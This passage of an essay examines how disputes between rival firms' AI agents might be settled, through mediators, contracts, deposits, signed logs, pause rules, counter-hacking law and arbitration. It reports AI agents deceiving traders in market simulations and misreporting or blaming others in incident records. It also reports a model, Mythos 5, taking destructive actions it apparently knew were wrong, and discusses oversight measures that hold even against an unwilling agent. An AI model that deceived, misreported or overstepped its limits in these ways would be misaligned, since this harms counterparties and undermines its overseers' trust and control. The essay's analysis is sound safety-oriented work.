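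These results are limited evidence about rivals, because each model met only a copy of itself and real rivals may use different models. If Mistral treats other models' payments as it treats those from its own copy, a GPT-5.5 agent could pay Mistral and still face retaliation. The trial also allowed only one further move, which is not enough to show whether peace lasts. The agents lost nothing real by paying, because the trial ended before the adjusted penalties could affect anything except the next decision.

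### Handing the move to a mediator

A delegated mediator prevents retaliation by making the agents' moves for them. In 2009 the game theorists Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz analysed mediators that play for any player who agrees, following a plan that everyone knows beforehand. The mediator has no power over players who refuse.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a suitable plan is to cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and to defect on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. With the usual payoffs, where higher scores are better, each agent now has three options:

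| | Birch cooperates | Birch defects | Birch delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alder cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| **Alder defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Alder delegates** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

If Birch delegates, Alder gets 3 points by delegating, 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating on its own. If Birch does anything else, Alder earns the same by delegating as by defecting. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting, and neither agent gains by withdrawing once both have delegated. This holds even if the two meet only once. However, it is also an equilibrium for both to defect without the mediator, since neither agent gains by being the only one to delegate.

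An agent cannot pretend to delegate and then defect, as long as the mediator controls its move. Between two retailers, that control would require routing all of both agents' traffic through the wholesale exchange. If Alder's agent could also reach Birch from a rented server, it could delegate and attack at the same time.

Researchers first tried such mediators with agents that learn by trial and error. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) warned that punishing players who don't delegate can also harm the mediator's own clients. In its alternative, each player submits a move and can give the mediator permission to change it. The mediator then looks for moves that raise the delegating players' total payoff without leaving any of them worse off. In simulations, this mediator achieved much better results than the punishing kind.

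Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained the mediator alongside the agents. When they trained it only to maximise the total payoff, some agents refused to delegate or exploited those that delegated. They fixed this with constraints that made delegating worthwhile for each agent. They also found that a mediator could do more if agents had to commit for several moves at a time, though this could also trap a victim with a faulty partner.

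### How language models chose mediators and contracts

Rivals may not agree on the mediator's plan. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had each agent propose a plan stating what the mediator would do for each possible number of delegating players. The agents then voted for every plan they approved of, and the plan with the most votes took effect, with ties broken at random. After the vote, each agent decided whether to delegate to the mediator.

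They used the same procedure for contracts, which attach a payment to each move and take effect only if everyone signs. For example, Alder and Birch could agree that whoever defects pays the other 3 points. If Birch cooperates, Alder gets 3 points for cooperating and 5 − 3 = 2 for defecting. If Birch defects, Alder gets 3 for cooperating, all of it from Birch's payment, and 1 for defecting, because the two payments cancel out. Alder does better by cooperating in both cases. This contract is full restitution agreed in advance, but any payment above 2 points would also make cooperating the better choice.

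The requirement that both sides sign matters because cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fails if players can only promise payments unilaterally. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2005 proof of this by Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie. They also note that some contract designs used with learning agents produced high total payoffs but divided them very unequally.

The experiment compared mediators and contracts with two ways of keeping the peace through memory. With repetition, the same agents played again with 80% probability after each round and saw the last three rounds. With reputation, they met new partners each round and saw the partners' recent records, and in one version also the records of the partners' earlier partners. There were four games:

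- the prisoner's dilemma;
- a public goods game with three players;
- a trust game, in which one player invests and the other decides whether to share the returns;
- the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers each name a price and the lower one gains at the other's expense.

The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Unlike Ufeoshi and colleagues, Tewolde and colleagues tested every combination of models, telling each agent to maximise its own points. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, where 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The figures for single games are calculated from the average payoffs.

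| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7.2% |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 22.7% |
| Reputation, partners only | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32.1% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 58.7% |
| Mediator | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 69.5% |
| Contract | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80.1% |

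In theory, each of these mechanisms can support full cooperation among sufficiently patient players, so the differences in results come from how the models used them. Reputation did worst partly because the models cooperated less with partners that had a record, even those that had cooperated in the last round, than with partners that had none. An exchange that publishes every member's offences may therefore do little to reduce conflict unless it also gives agents a rule for interpreting the record.

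Mediators failed mainly because weaker models did not use them consistently. GPT-4o achieved only 24% of the possible gain with a mediator, while both versions of Gemini and Claude achieved more than 85%. A single refusal to delegate was especially harmful in the public goods game. The mediator could base its move on how many players had delegated, but it had to make the same move for all of them. It could therefore respond to one holdout only by withdrawing cooperation from everybody, whereas a contract could charge the free rider alone.

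Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that scored best. Cooperation then rose to at least 99% of the possible gain, whether the agents had repetition, mediators or contracts. This is encouraging for markets in which firms replace agents that perform poorly, but not for a firm whose rival keeps using an old one. In the simulation, as in the main experiment, every move was recorded correctly and every contract was enforced.

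### What happens when agents make errors

An execution error does little damage when both agents have delegated. The mediator in the table above chooses its moves according to who has delegated, regardless of what happened on the last move, so an accidental defection does not lead to retaliation. If 1% of moves go wrong, the two agents average 2.99 points, as much as two unconditional cooperators, while a rival that refuses to delegate and always defects gets only about 1 point a move. The drawback is that the mediator does not respond to persistent faults either. If Alder's update disrupts Birch for forty moves, the mediator cooperates throughout, and Birch's only defence is to withdraw.

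Contracts handle execution errors by making the offender compensate the victim. Birch gets its 3 points back, so it has no loss to retaliate for. Apologies should also work after accidents, but neither experiment gave an agent an accident to explain. The prompts in *From Apology to Action* told the offender that it had chosen to defect.

If Birch misreads Alder's behaviour, a mediator still prevents retaliation, since the mediator's plan doesn't depend on Birch's reading. A contract depends on the accuracy of the record that triggers the payment. Suppose the exchange's records correctly name the offender in 80% of defections, and wrongly name each agent on 5% of its cooperative moves. Defecting then raises Alder's chance of paying by 75 percentage points, so the payment must exceed 2/0.75, or 2.67 points, to deter it. Full restitution of 3 points is enough. False charges also do less harm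 than mistaken retaliation, because each payment goes to the other agent, and the payments roughly even out if both agents face the same error rate. A voluntary apology offers no such protection against misreadings, because an innocent agent has no reason to apologise.

Misattribution is harder to deal with. Suppose Cedar floods Birch with traffic from a server that Alder also uses. If Alder and Birch have both delegated to the mediator, it keeps them from attacking each other even if it doesn't know who sent the traffic. But it cannot compensate Birch or deter Cedar. A contract might charge Alder for Cedar's attack, and a payment from Alder might satisfy Birch, so that nobody looks for the culprit.

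An experiment on a mobile phone network illustrates how a third party can help without assigning blame. In *Taming the Agentic RAN* (2026), one AI agent set how much capacity to reserve for groups of users, while another tried to save resources by shrinking the total. Left alone, they repeatedly drove the settings up and down. A rule-based arbiter, which checked each proposal against a physical limit before it took effect, reduced the swings in one reserved share from 10.4 units to 1.4 and in total capacity from 8.4 to 0.4. In five runs it rejected 548 proposals, 98% of them because they would have reserved more capacity than existed. No physical limit separates a hostile query to Birch's server from a legitimate one, but an agreed maximum query rate would serve a similar purpose.

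### Go-betweens and arbitrators run by AI

Most tests of mediators have involved people on at least one side. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), human sellers argued with an AI buyer, with or without a mediator who could intervene. The title summarizes the result for AI mediators. Much of such a mediator's value may come from calming angry sellers, which might matter less between two software agents. Finding a deal that both sides prefer would still be useful.

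*LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) studies a language model that keeps each side's information confidential and proposes terms that bind only if both accept. To the researchers' knowledge, no earlier published study had placed such a model between two real parties. The arrangement would suit rivals because Birch could disclose what an outage really cost without giving Alder a figure to use against it, and either principal could refuse the terms. But the model could propose a bad settlement if both sides gave it false information.

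Fully simulated disputes can hide this problem. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), language models play the disputants and the mediator. Although the mediator's task includes verifying the key facts, the simulation supplies them. This setup can show whether the mediator drafts a sensible settlement, but not whether it would notice that Cedar had caused the harm.

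### False claims for compensation

Compensation gives agents a reason to falsely claim harm. A successful false claim earns Birch a payment of 3 points, whereas disrupting Alder's system gains only 2. A false claim is also safer than an attack, because Alder may not be able to prove that the outage never happened. If an agent's own report of harm automatically triggered payment, honest agents would soon stop signing contracts.

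Agents do make false statements when they can profit from them. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated second-hand markets of 100 agents and gave 20 of them different models and instructions. Under ordinary instructions, all five tested models tried to promise the same item to several buyers. When told to exploit other traders, they increased their simulated weekly earnings from $20 to $33 per agent, mostly by selling items they had never held. The share of their agreed deals that went through despite a missing item or an overstated condition rose from 15.4% to 33.4%. The agents could not claim refunds, so this is indirect evidence about compensation, but agents that sell items they don't have might also claim compensation for outages that never happened.

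One safeguard is to pay only for claims that somebody has checked. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) let sellers back their descriptions of goods with a deposit. A buyer could challenge a description for a fixed fee and received the deposit, minus the fee, if a check showed the description was false. GPT-4o played both buyers and sellers. Sellers deceived buyers when only their reputation was at stake, and enforceable deposits reduced the deception. The check was always right because the simulation had access to each item's true quality.

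A fee can discourage false claims even if the check on them is imperfect. Suppose the exchange reaches the right verdict 80% of the time, and a claimant loses a fee only if its claim fails. A false claim for 3 points succeeds one time in five, so it gains 0.6 points on average before the fee. A fee of 0.75 points, lost the other four times, cancels that gain. An honest victim would still gain 2.25 points on average from claiming. If the verdict were right only 60% of the time, the fee would have to rise to 2 points, and an honest victim would gain just 1 point on average.

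*SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between AI agents, warns that an offender could also target whoever does the checking, by bribing or secretly controlling the agent that decides when to release a deposit.

### Offending and then paying

Whether an agent can profit by offending and then compensating the other side depends on how much it gives and what happens next. In *From Apology to Action*, Mistral's offenders gave 3.5 points on average. Its 30 trials were split evenly among the three games, across which an offender gains an average of 3 points, so offending and then compensating was slightly worse than cooperating. But 22 of Gemini's 30 offenders and 16 of Claude's apologised without giving any compensation. In 9 of those 16 Claude trials, both sides then cooperated, so the offender kept its whole gain after sending only a short message.

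An agent can also pay and then offend again. Claude's offenders did this in 9 of the 14 trials in which they paid, and in 3 of them the victim had gone back to cooperating. In the conventional game, an agent that defects, pays 3 points and defects again against a cooperating victim has a total penalty of 3 over the two moves, compared with 4 if it had cooperated throughout. The payment is more than enough to deter a single offence, but it fails as a deterrent if it also leads the victim to trust the offender on the next move.

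A contract closes this gap by charging for every recorded offence, including those committed just after a payment. When payments are voluntary, the victim has to protect itself, for instance by treating a payment as settling only past harm and retaliating as usual if the offender defects again. Trials with several rounds after the payment could show whether the models do this and whether repeat offenders learn to stop.

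## Proposed rules and infrastructure for disputes between agents

Contracts and deposits reduced conflict in the experiments partly because the software recorded every move correctly and enforced every payment. Rival firms would have to arrange their own record-keeping and enforcement. Researchers, standards writers and lawmakers have designed many of the parts they would need, but hardly anyone has tested them between rivals, so it is unclear whether they would reduce conflict there.

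How much a firm can arrange depends on where its agents meet others. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, separate platforms whose members accept common rules from the open internet, where a firm should treat any unfamiliar agent as possibly hostile. The wholesale exchange that Alder and Birch use has members, so it could make dispute rules a condition of trading there. The night of Alder's faulty update might then go like this:

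| Time | What happens | What makes it possible |
|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | Alder's agent repeats its stock query, and Birch's ordering system fails | |
| 2:01 | Birch's agent blocks the queries and looks up who answers for them | An agent ID linked to Alder |
| 2:02 | Birch's agent notifies Alder's agent and Alder's night staff | An incident channel |
| 2:10 | Alder's staff stop the queries, and neither agent may do anything stronger until morning | A pause rule |
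| 9:00 | Staff compare both firms' logs with the exchange's own | Signed logs |
| 11:00 | Birch claims for its lost orders, and Alder admits the fault but disputes the sum | Membership terms |
| Next day | An arbitrator sets the sum, and the exchange pays it out of Alder's deposit | Arbitration and deposits |

### Finding the principal

Birch's agent first needs the name of someone responsible for the traffic. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) proposed identity binding, which means checking the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent or its actions. A trusted intermediary could keep the identity private and disclose it after harm occurs, much as internet providers disclose customers' details in criminal investigations.

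An agent ID would identify a single running copy of an agent, because copies of the same model can have different users. It could also link any helper agents to the agent that created them. An internet address does neither reliably, since it can change and several users can share it. Birch could therefore mistake a third retailer on a rented server for Alder. An ID wouldn't help identify an attacker who doesn't use one, but the exchange could refuse traffic from agents without IDs.

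*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on liability, proposes that agents act through a legal entity called an A-corp, which signs each action with a digital key. Investigators could then trace an action through the chain of keys to the A-corp and the person behind it.

Current standards provide only part of this. A2A, Google's standard for communication between agents, lets operators publish an Agent Card, a file listing an agent's name, skills and security requirements. Signing the card is optional, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out, and A2A leaves organisations to settle their legal relationship themselves. Qian, Fang and Li (2026), in *MPAC*, argue that A2A assumes a single principal with authority over every agent, whereas *Law at the Speed of AI* treats it as a standard for use between organisations. On either reading, A2A would not establish what Alder owes Birch.

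### Payment standards cover purchases, not outages

AP2, Google's standard for purchases by agents, is stricter about identity and consent. When nobody is present to approve a purchase, the user signs limits in advance and the agent signs each purchase. The seller and the payment processor then return signed receipts. The specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, treats these documents as evidence in disputes but does not cover how to resolve them, and it contains no refund procedure. Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, according to the project's home page, *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*.

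*ADRP* (Stone, 2026) is a draft protocol for resolving disputes, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force in April. A third party holds the buyer's money in escrow until a ruling releases, refunds or splits it. The draft comes from a single company, SwarmSync.AI, and covers only disputes between businesses in the United States. It was due to expire on 27 October unless renewed.

| | Identity | Refunds | Disputes |
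|---|---|---|---|
| **A2A** | Agent Cards, with optional signatures | Not a payment standard | Left to the organisations |
| **AP2 v0.2** | Signed limits, purchases and receipts | No procedure | Evidence only |
| **ADRP (draft)** | A signed token for each principal | From escrow, after a ruling | Panels of AI systems or people |

None of this would help Alder and Birch directly. They are two buyers on the same exchange and have no deal with each other, so there is no purchase to refund and no money in escrow. Their dispute is more like a collision than a bad sale. The exchange would have to add its own rule to the membership terms, for instance that a member whose agent disrupts another member's system must compensate the victim for its losses, whatever the cause of the disruption. It could also set fixed payments for common harms, as early English law did for injuries.

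### What signed logs can settle

Reid and colleagues recommend a shared, tamper-evident log of agents' actions, in which each firm signs the records of its own agents. In the usual design, each entry contains a hash, a short code calculated from the contents of the previous entry. If someone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. If Alder also sends its latest hash to the exchange every minute, it can't rewrite the night's records in the morning without detection.

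A signature shows that Alder stands by a record, but the record can still be false or incomplete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which an agent's signed log passes every check, but the mail gateway recorded an email that isn't in the log. The account was shared, so nobody can establish whether the agent sent the email. For another email in the same case, separately written logs from the agent, the server and the gateway agree, which settles whether the agent sent it. The exchange should therefore keep its own record of traffic between members and not rely on theirs.

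Agents can also misreport events in records that are formally valid. In one exercise in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), an agent directing the response to a security incident and an agent doing the forensics both filed valid records but disagreed about where the incident had started. In another, an agent blamed a delay partly on a marketing agent that had supplied no record, though nobody had messaged that agent. Raw traffic data should count for more than the agents' explanations of it. Partial logging that catches only some attacks can also weaken deterrence against the rest.

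### Asking before answering

An incident channel would give every operator a known address for questions about a harm, with somebody obliged to reply. It might have shortened the days of uncertainty after the Hugging Face break-in. Chan and colleagues propose that agents as well as people file incident reports, with filters to stop floods of false reports. Reid and colleagues would require members of a platform to share incident reports and agree in advance on a joint response.

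Under Stone's draft, an agent may raise an alarm by sending a short, non-binding flag, but only its principal, or a delegate the principal has named, can file a dispute. In smaller disputes, the flag expires after 72 hours unless the principal confirms it. Birch's agent could therefore report the outage within a second without committing Birch to a dispute.

MPAC, the protocol by Qian and colleagues, is designed to catch conflicts before they cause harm. Agents announce what they plan to change, and a coordinating program compares the plans. If two plans overlap, the program sends both sides a report listing the parties, the kind of conflict and its severity. Each side can mark the report as seen, accepted or disputed. If nobody resolves the conflict in time, the program blocks further changes to the contested resource, and an arbiter named in advance can then settle the dispute.

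In a test with three agents reviewing code, coordination took 3 seconds with MPAC, compared with 69 seconds when the agents took turns and a person mediated. The test measured speed among agents that had no reason to harm one another. MPAC suits the contest over one backend, where each agent had a plan it could have announced. It would have helped Alder less, because Alder's agent could not have announced an accident in advance.

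### What an agent may do alone

Asking takes time, and Birch's agent has to protect the ordering system meanwhile. A rule for the exchange could sort its possible responses by how much harm they would do if Alder turned out to be innocent:

| Response | Who decides | When |
|---|---|---|
| Save logs, block the repeated queries, ask for an explanation | Birch's agent | At once |
| Withdraw Birch's own orders and stop sharing data with Alder | Birch's agent, with a person reviewing it later | At once |
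| Ask the exchange to suspend Alder, or file a claim | A person at Birch | After the pause |
| Flood or disable Alder's system | Nobody at Birch | Never |

This pause has to give people time to read logs, so it needs a limit in hours, unlike the five-second trading halt of 2010. If one side doesn't reply, the exchange's duty officer decides. Reid and colleagues recommend forced delays between an agent's decision and its effect on a market, and human approval of irreversible commitments. They offer no trial showing how long a delay should be.

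Human approval works only if people pay attention. Chan and colleagues warn that staff may ignore requests that are too frequent or hard to follow, and may trust an automated system without checking it. So Birch's night staff should not have to approve every blocked query.

The pause should also work even if the agent is unwilling to obey it, because Mythos 5 sometimes took destructive actions that it apparently recognised as wrong. A separate program can hold the passwords and tools for stronger responses and release them only after a person approves. Chan and colleagues also suggest giving agents a separate channel into a service. The exchange could then suspend Alder's agent while Alder's staff continued to order by hand.

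### Counter-hacking law in the United States

American law already draws much the same line between defence and counterattack. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and deliberately damaging one by sending it code. *Cyber Offense* (Raghavan, Engelking and Tang, 2026) explains that being the victim of an attack does not excuse either act. Birch may monitor its own network and block or trap what arrives there, but flooding Alder's server in return would be illegal. A separate 2015 law that protects such defensive measures was up for renewal later in 2026.

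Using an AI agent does not remove the liability. Raghavan and colleagues describe an agent that has permission to act against intruders and follows one out of the company's network into a third party's computers. The agent's operator, its developer and the company that deployed it could all be liable, and an innocent third party could sue for damages. Even a hidden tracker in a stolen file may break the law if it keeps reporting from the thief's machine.

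Counterattacks can provoke retaliation too. When the FBI and its partners disrupted Flax Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation, the hackers flooded them with traffic and stopped only when they realised whom they were attacking. A retailer could not count on its identity to stop an attack. It is safer to ask a court for help, as Microsoft did in 2020 when it got an emergency order to disable the servers of a criminal network called Trickbot.

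The presidential memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (12 August 2026) creates a narrow federal exception, a programme in which vetted American companies may spy on and disrupt foreign criminal groups. Officials from the Justice and Homeland Security departments must approve each operation in writing, and the company acts under government control. The departments may require a bond of at least $1 million, which a company forfeits if it breaks its contract. A company that finds it has hit an American target by mistake must stop and report it.

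The programme gives Birch no right to attack Alder, and the law firm Crowell & Moring reminded companies that the old act still applies to anything they do beyond their own networks. The detailed procedures were due in October. *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 15 October that payment and legal protection for the companies were still unresolved. In July, Senator Mike Lee's office announced a bill that would go further, in *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks* (2026). It would let the president license private hackers through "letters of marque", the old permits for privateers.

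Misattribution is a serious risk in the new programme. Under the memorandum, officials assume that a foreign group does not belong to a government unless clear intelligence shows that it does. If they are wrong, an operation against supposed criminals is an attack on a state. The law firm Steptoe warns that even operations against real criminals could lead rival states that work with those criminals to step up their own attacks, including on the participating companies.

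### Paying for the damage

Once both firms accept that Alder's update caused the outage, Birch still has to collect its money. Some harms have a simpler remedy. Chan and colleagues propose rollbacks, which reverse an agent's actions, and Reid and colleagues propose clearance periods, during which a principal can cancel a deal before it takes effect. The exchange could undo a mistaken bulk order, but not the orders that Birch's customers placed elsewhere during the outage.

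A deposit is the surest source of payment because the exchange already holds it. It also helps with claims against an A-corp or any other company that owns too little to be worth suing. But members have to tie up money, which is harder for a small retailer than for a large one.

Insurance spreads that cost, but it can weaken the incentive to be careful. In the earlier game, where a defection gains 2 points and full restitution costs 3, Alder profits from defecting if its insurer pays more than 1 of the 3. An insurer that can't tell accidents from attacks should therefore leave Alder to pay at least two thirds of each claim. An insurer that can tell them apart can cover accidents generously and exclude deliberate harm, as liability policies usually do. Such a policy would also discourage retaliation, since Birch would have to pay for the damage from its own counterattack.

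Insurers might help contain disputes between agents, as relatives did in feuding societies. An insurer that covers both firms loses money on every further outage, so it has good reason to call both firms at any hour and urge them to stop.

An insurer can also make cover conditional on agent IDs, proper logs and a pause rule. The exchange might struggle to impose these requirements by itself.

### Who decides

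Alder and Birch may agree about the fault but still disagree about how much is owed. Stone's draft has each principal sign an arbitration agreement before it deploys an agent, so that the parties don't have to negotiate one during a dispute. Code settles questions such as whether a signature is valid or an agent exceeded its authority, and panels settle questions of judgment, such as whether the goods were of acceptable quality. AI panels must rule on disputes of up to $1,000 within four hours, and human panels must rule on larger ones within 24 hours. Either side can appeal once.

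The draft's fees look too low to deter false claims. A buyer pays a filing fee of 10% of the price, which is refunded if the buyer wins and can be forfeited in full if the panel finds the claim frivolous. The loser also pays the arbitrators 2% of the price. A buyer who files a false claim for a full refund therefore risks 12% of the price, and profits on average unless the panel rejects at least 89% of such claims. On a $100,000 deal, a $1,000 cap on the filing fee lowers the risk to 3% and raises the required rejection rate to 97%. If the panel misses its deadline, the buyer automatically gets a refund, which rewards buyers for overloading the panel with cases.

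AI arbitrators make sense for claims too small to justify paying a person to hear them. A panel of five copies of one model would be little better than a single copy, because copies tend to make the same mistakes. For an outage that costs Birch thousands of dollars, an AI system could prepare the timeline and a person could make the decision. Each principal should also approve any settlement that gives up more than money, since agents can agree to truces that sacrifice what their users wanted.

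### When the principals are states

A court can seize a firm's assets to enforce an arbitration award, and under the New York Convention of 1958 most countries' courts enforce commercial awards made abroad. Two states that run cyber agents against each other have no court with that power over them, so they have to agree on who appoints the arbitrators. The United States and Britain did this in 1871, after Confederate warships built in Britain destroyed American merchant ships. Each named one arbitrator, and Italy, Switzerland and Brazil named the other three. The tribunal awarded the United States $15.5 million, which Britain paid.

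Hostile states have also used a deposit. In 1981, with Algeria mediating, Iran and the United States created a claims tribunal with three members from each side and three others, whom an outside authority appointed if the two sides could not agree. Iran placed $1 billion of its frozen assets in an account for paying successful American claimants and promised to refill it whenever it fell below $500 million. Claimants could collect without Iran's cooperation in each case, although Iran later stopped refilling the account.

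Without a deposit, enforcement depends on politics. If a state ignores a judgment of the International Court of Justice, the winner can ask the UN Security Council to act, but any of the five permanent members can veto a measure against itself or an ally. Several of those five are among the states most likely to run advanced cyber agents.

International law limits retaliation while a dispute is unresolved. Under articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state may answer an unlawful act with proportionate measures short of force. It should normally first ask the other state to stop and offer to negotiate. It must suspend the measures once the unlawful act has ended and the dispute is before a tribunal that can make binding decisions. The target of a lawful countermeasure has no right to retaliate, which is also the rule in contrite tit-for-tat. Both systems share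 a weakness, because each side judges for itself who began the quarrel.

### Objections and replies

A deposit works fairly well against agents that discard their identities, because they have to pay again to return under a new name. Stolen identities are harder to deal with, since their misuse produces convincing evidence against an innocent firm. The exchange can cancel stolen keys quickly and ask the owner for an explanation before charging the deposit, but it can't rule out mistakes.

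Firms will be reluctant to show rivals their logs, which may reveal prices, suppliers and security weaknesses. Hashes let Alder commit to its records without disclosing them. After an incident, an independent examiner could read the records for the relevant hour and tell Birch only what it needs to know. Reid and colleagues also suggest cryptographic methods for proving a claim, such as that a party has sufficient funds, without revealing the details behind it. Some exposure is unavoidable because the examiner has to see enough to notice a missing entry.

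A pause can reward whoever attacks first. Suppose Alder attacks deliberately, Birch's defences fail, and the pause lasts ten moves. Alder gains 20 points and Birch loses 30. If Alder's deposit is only 15 points, Alder can forfeit it, disappear, and still be 5 points ahead. The exchange can reduce this risk by letting victims defend themselves throughout the pause, suspending an agent that keeps attacking, and scaling the deposit to the length of the pause. No deposit makes a pause safe against an attack that would put Birch out of business, so the exchange needs the power to stop such an attack immediately.

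Arbitrators may favour whoever pays or appoints them. Chan and colleagues give the example of TrustARC, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. The sites it certified were less trustworthy than others. Under Stone's draft, arbitrators are chosen at random, but from a list that SwarmSync.AI compiles. Losing claimants' fees help fund the arbitrator pool, which gives arbitrators a reason to reject claims. It would be better to let both sides strike names from the list and to pay arbitrators the same whatever they decide.

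A channel for making peace could also help rivals fix prices, and a cartel could disguise its side payments as compensation. The exchange can limit incident messages to fixed fields, such as the time, the fault and the loss, keep pricing agents off the channel, and audit claims that don't match an outage in its own records. Reid and colleagues note that structured messages leave fewer ways to collude, but agents can still signal through the amounts or timing of their bids, or match prices without any messages. Closing the incident channel would therefore not prevent collusion, and it would remove the quickest way for Alder to tell Birch that the flood was an accident.
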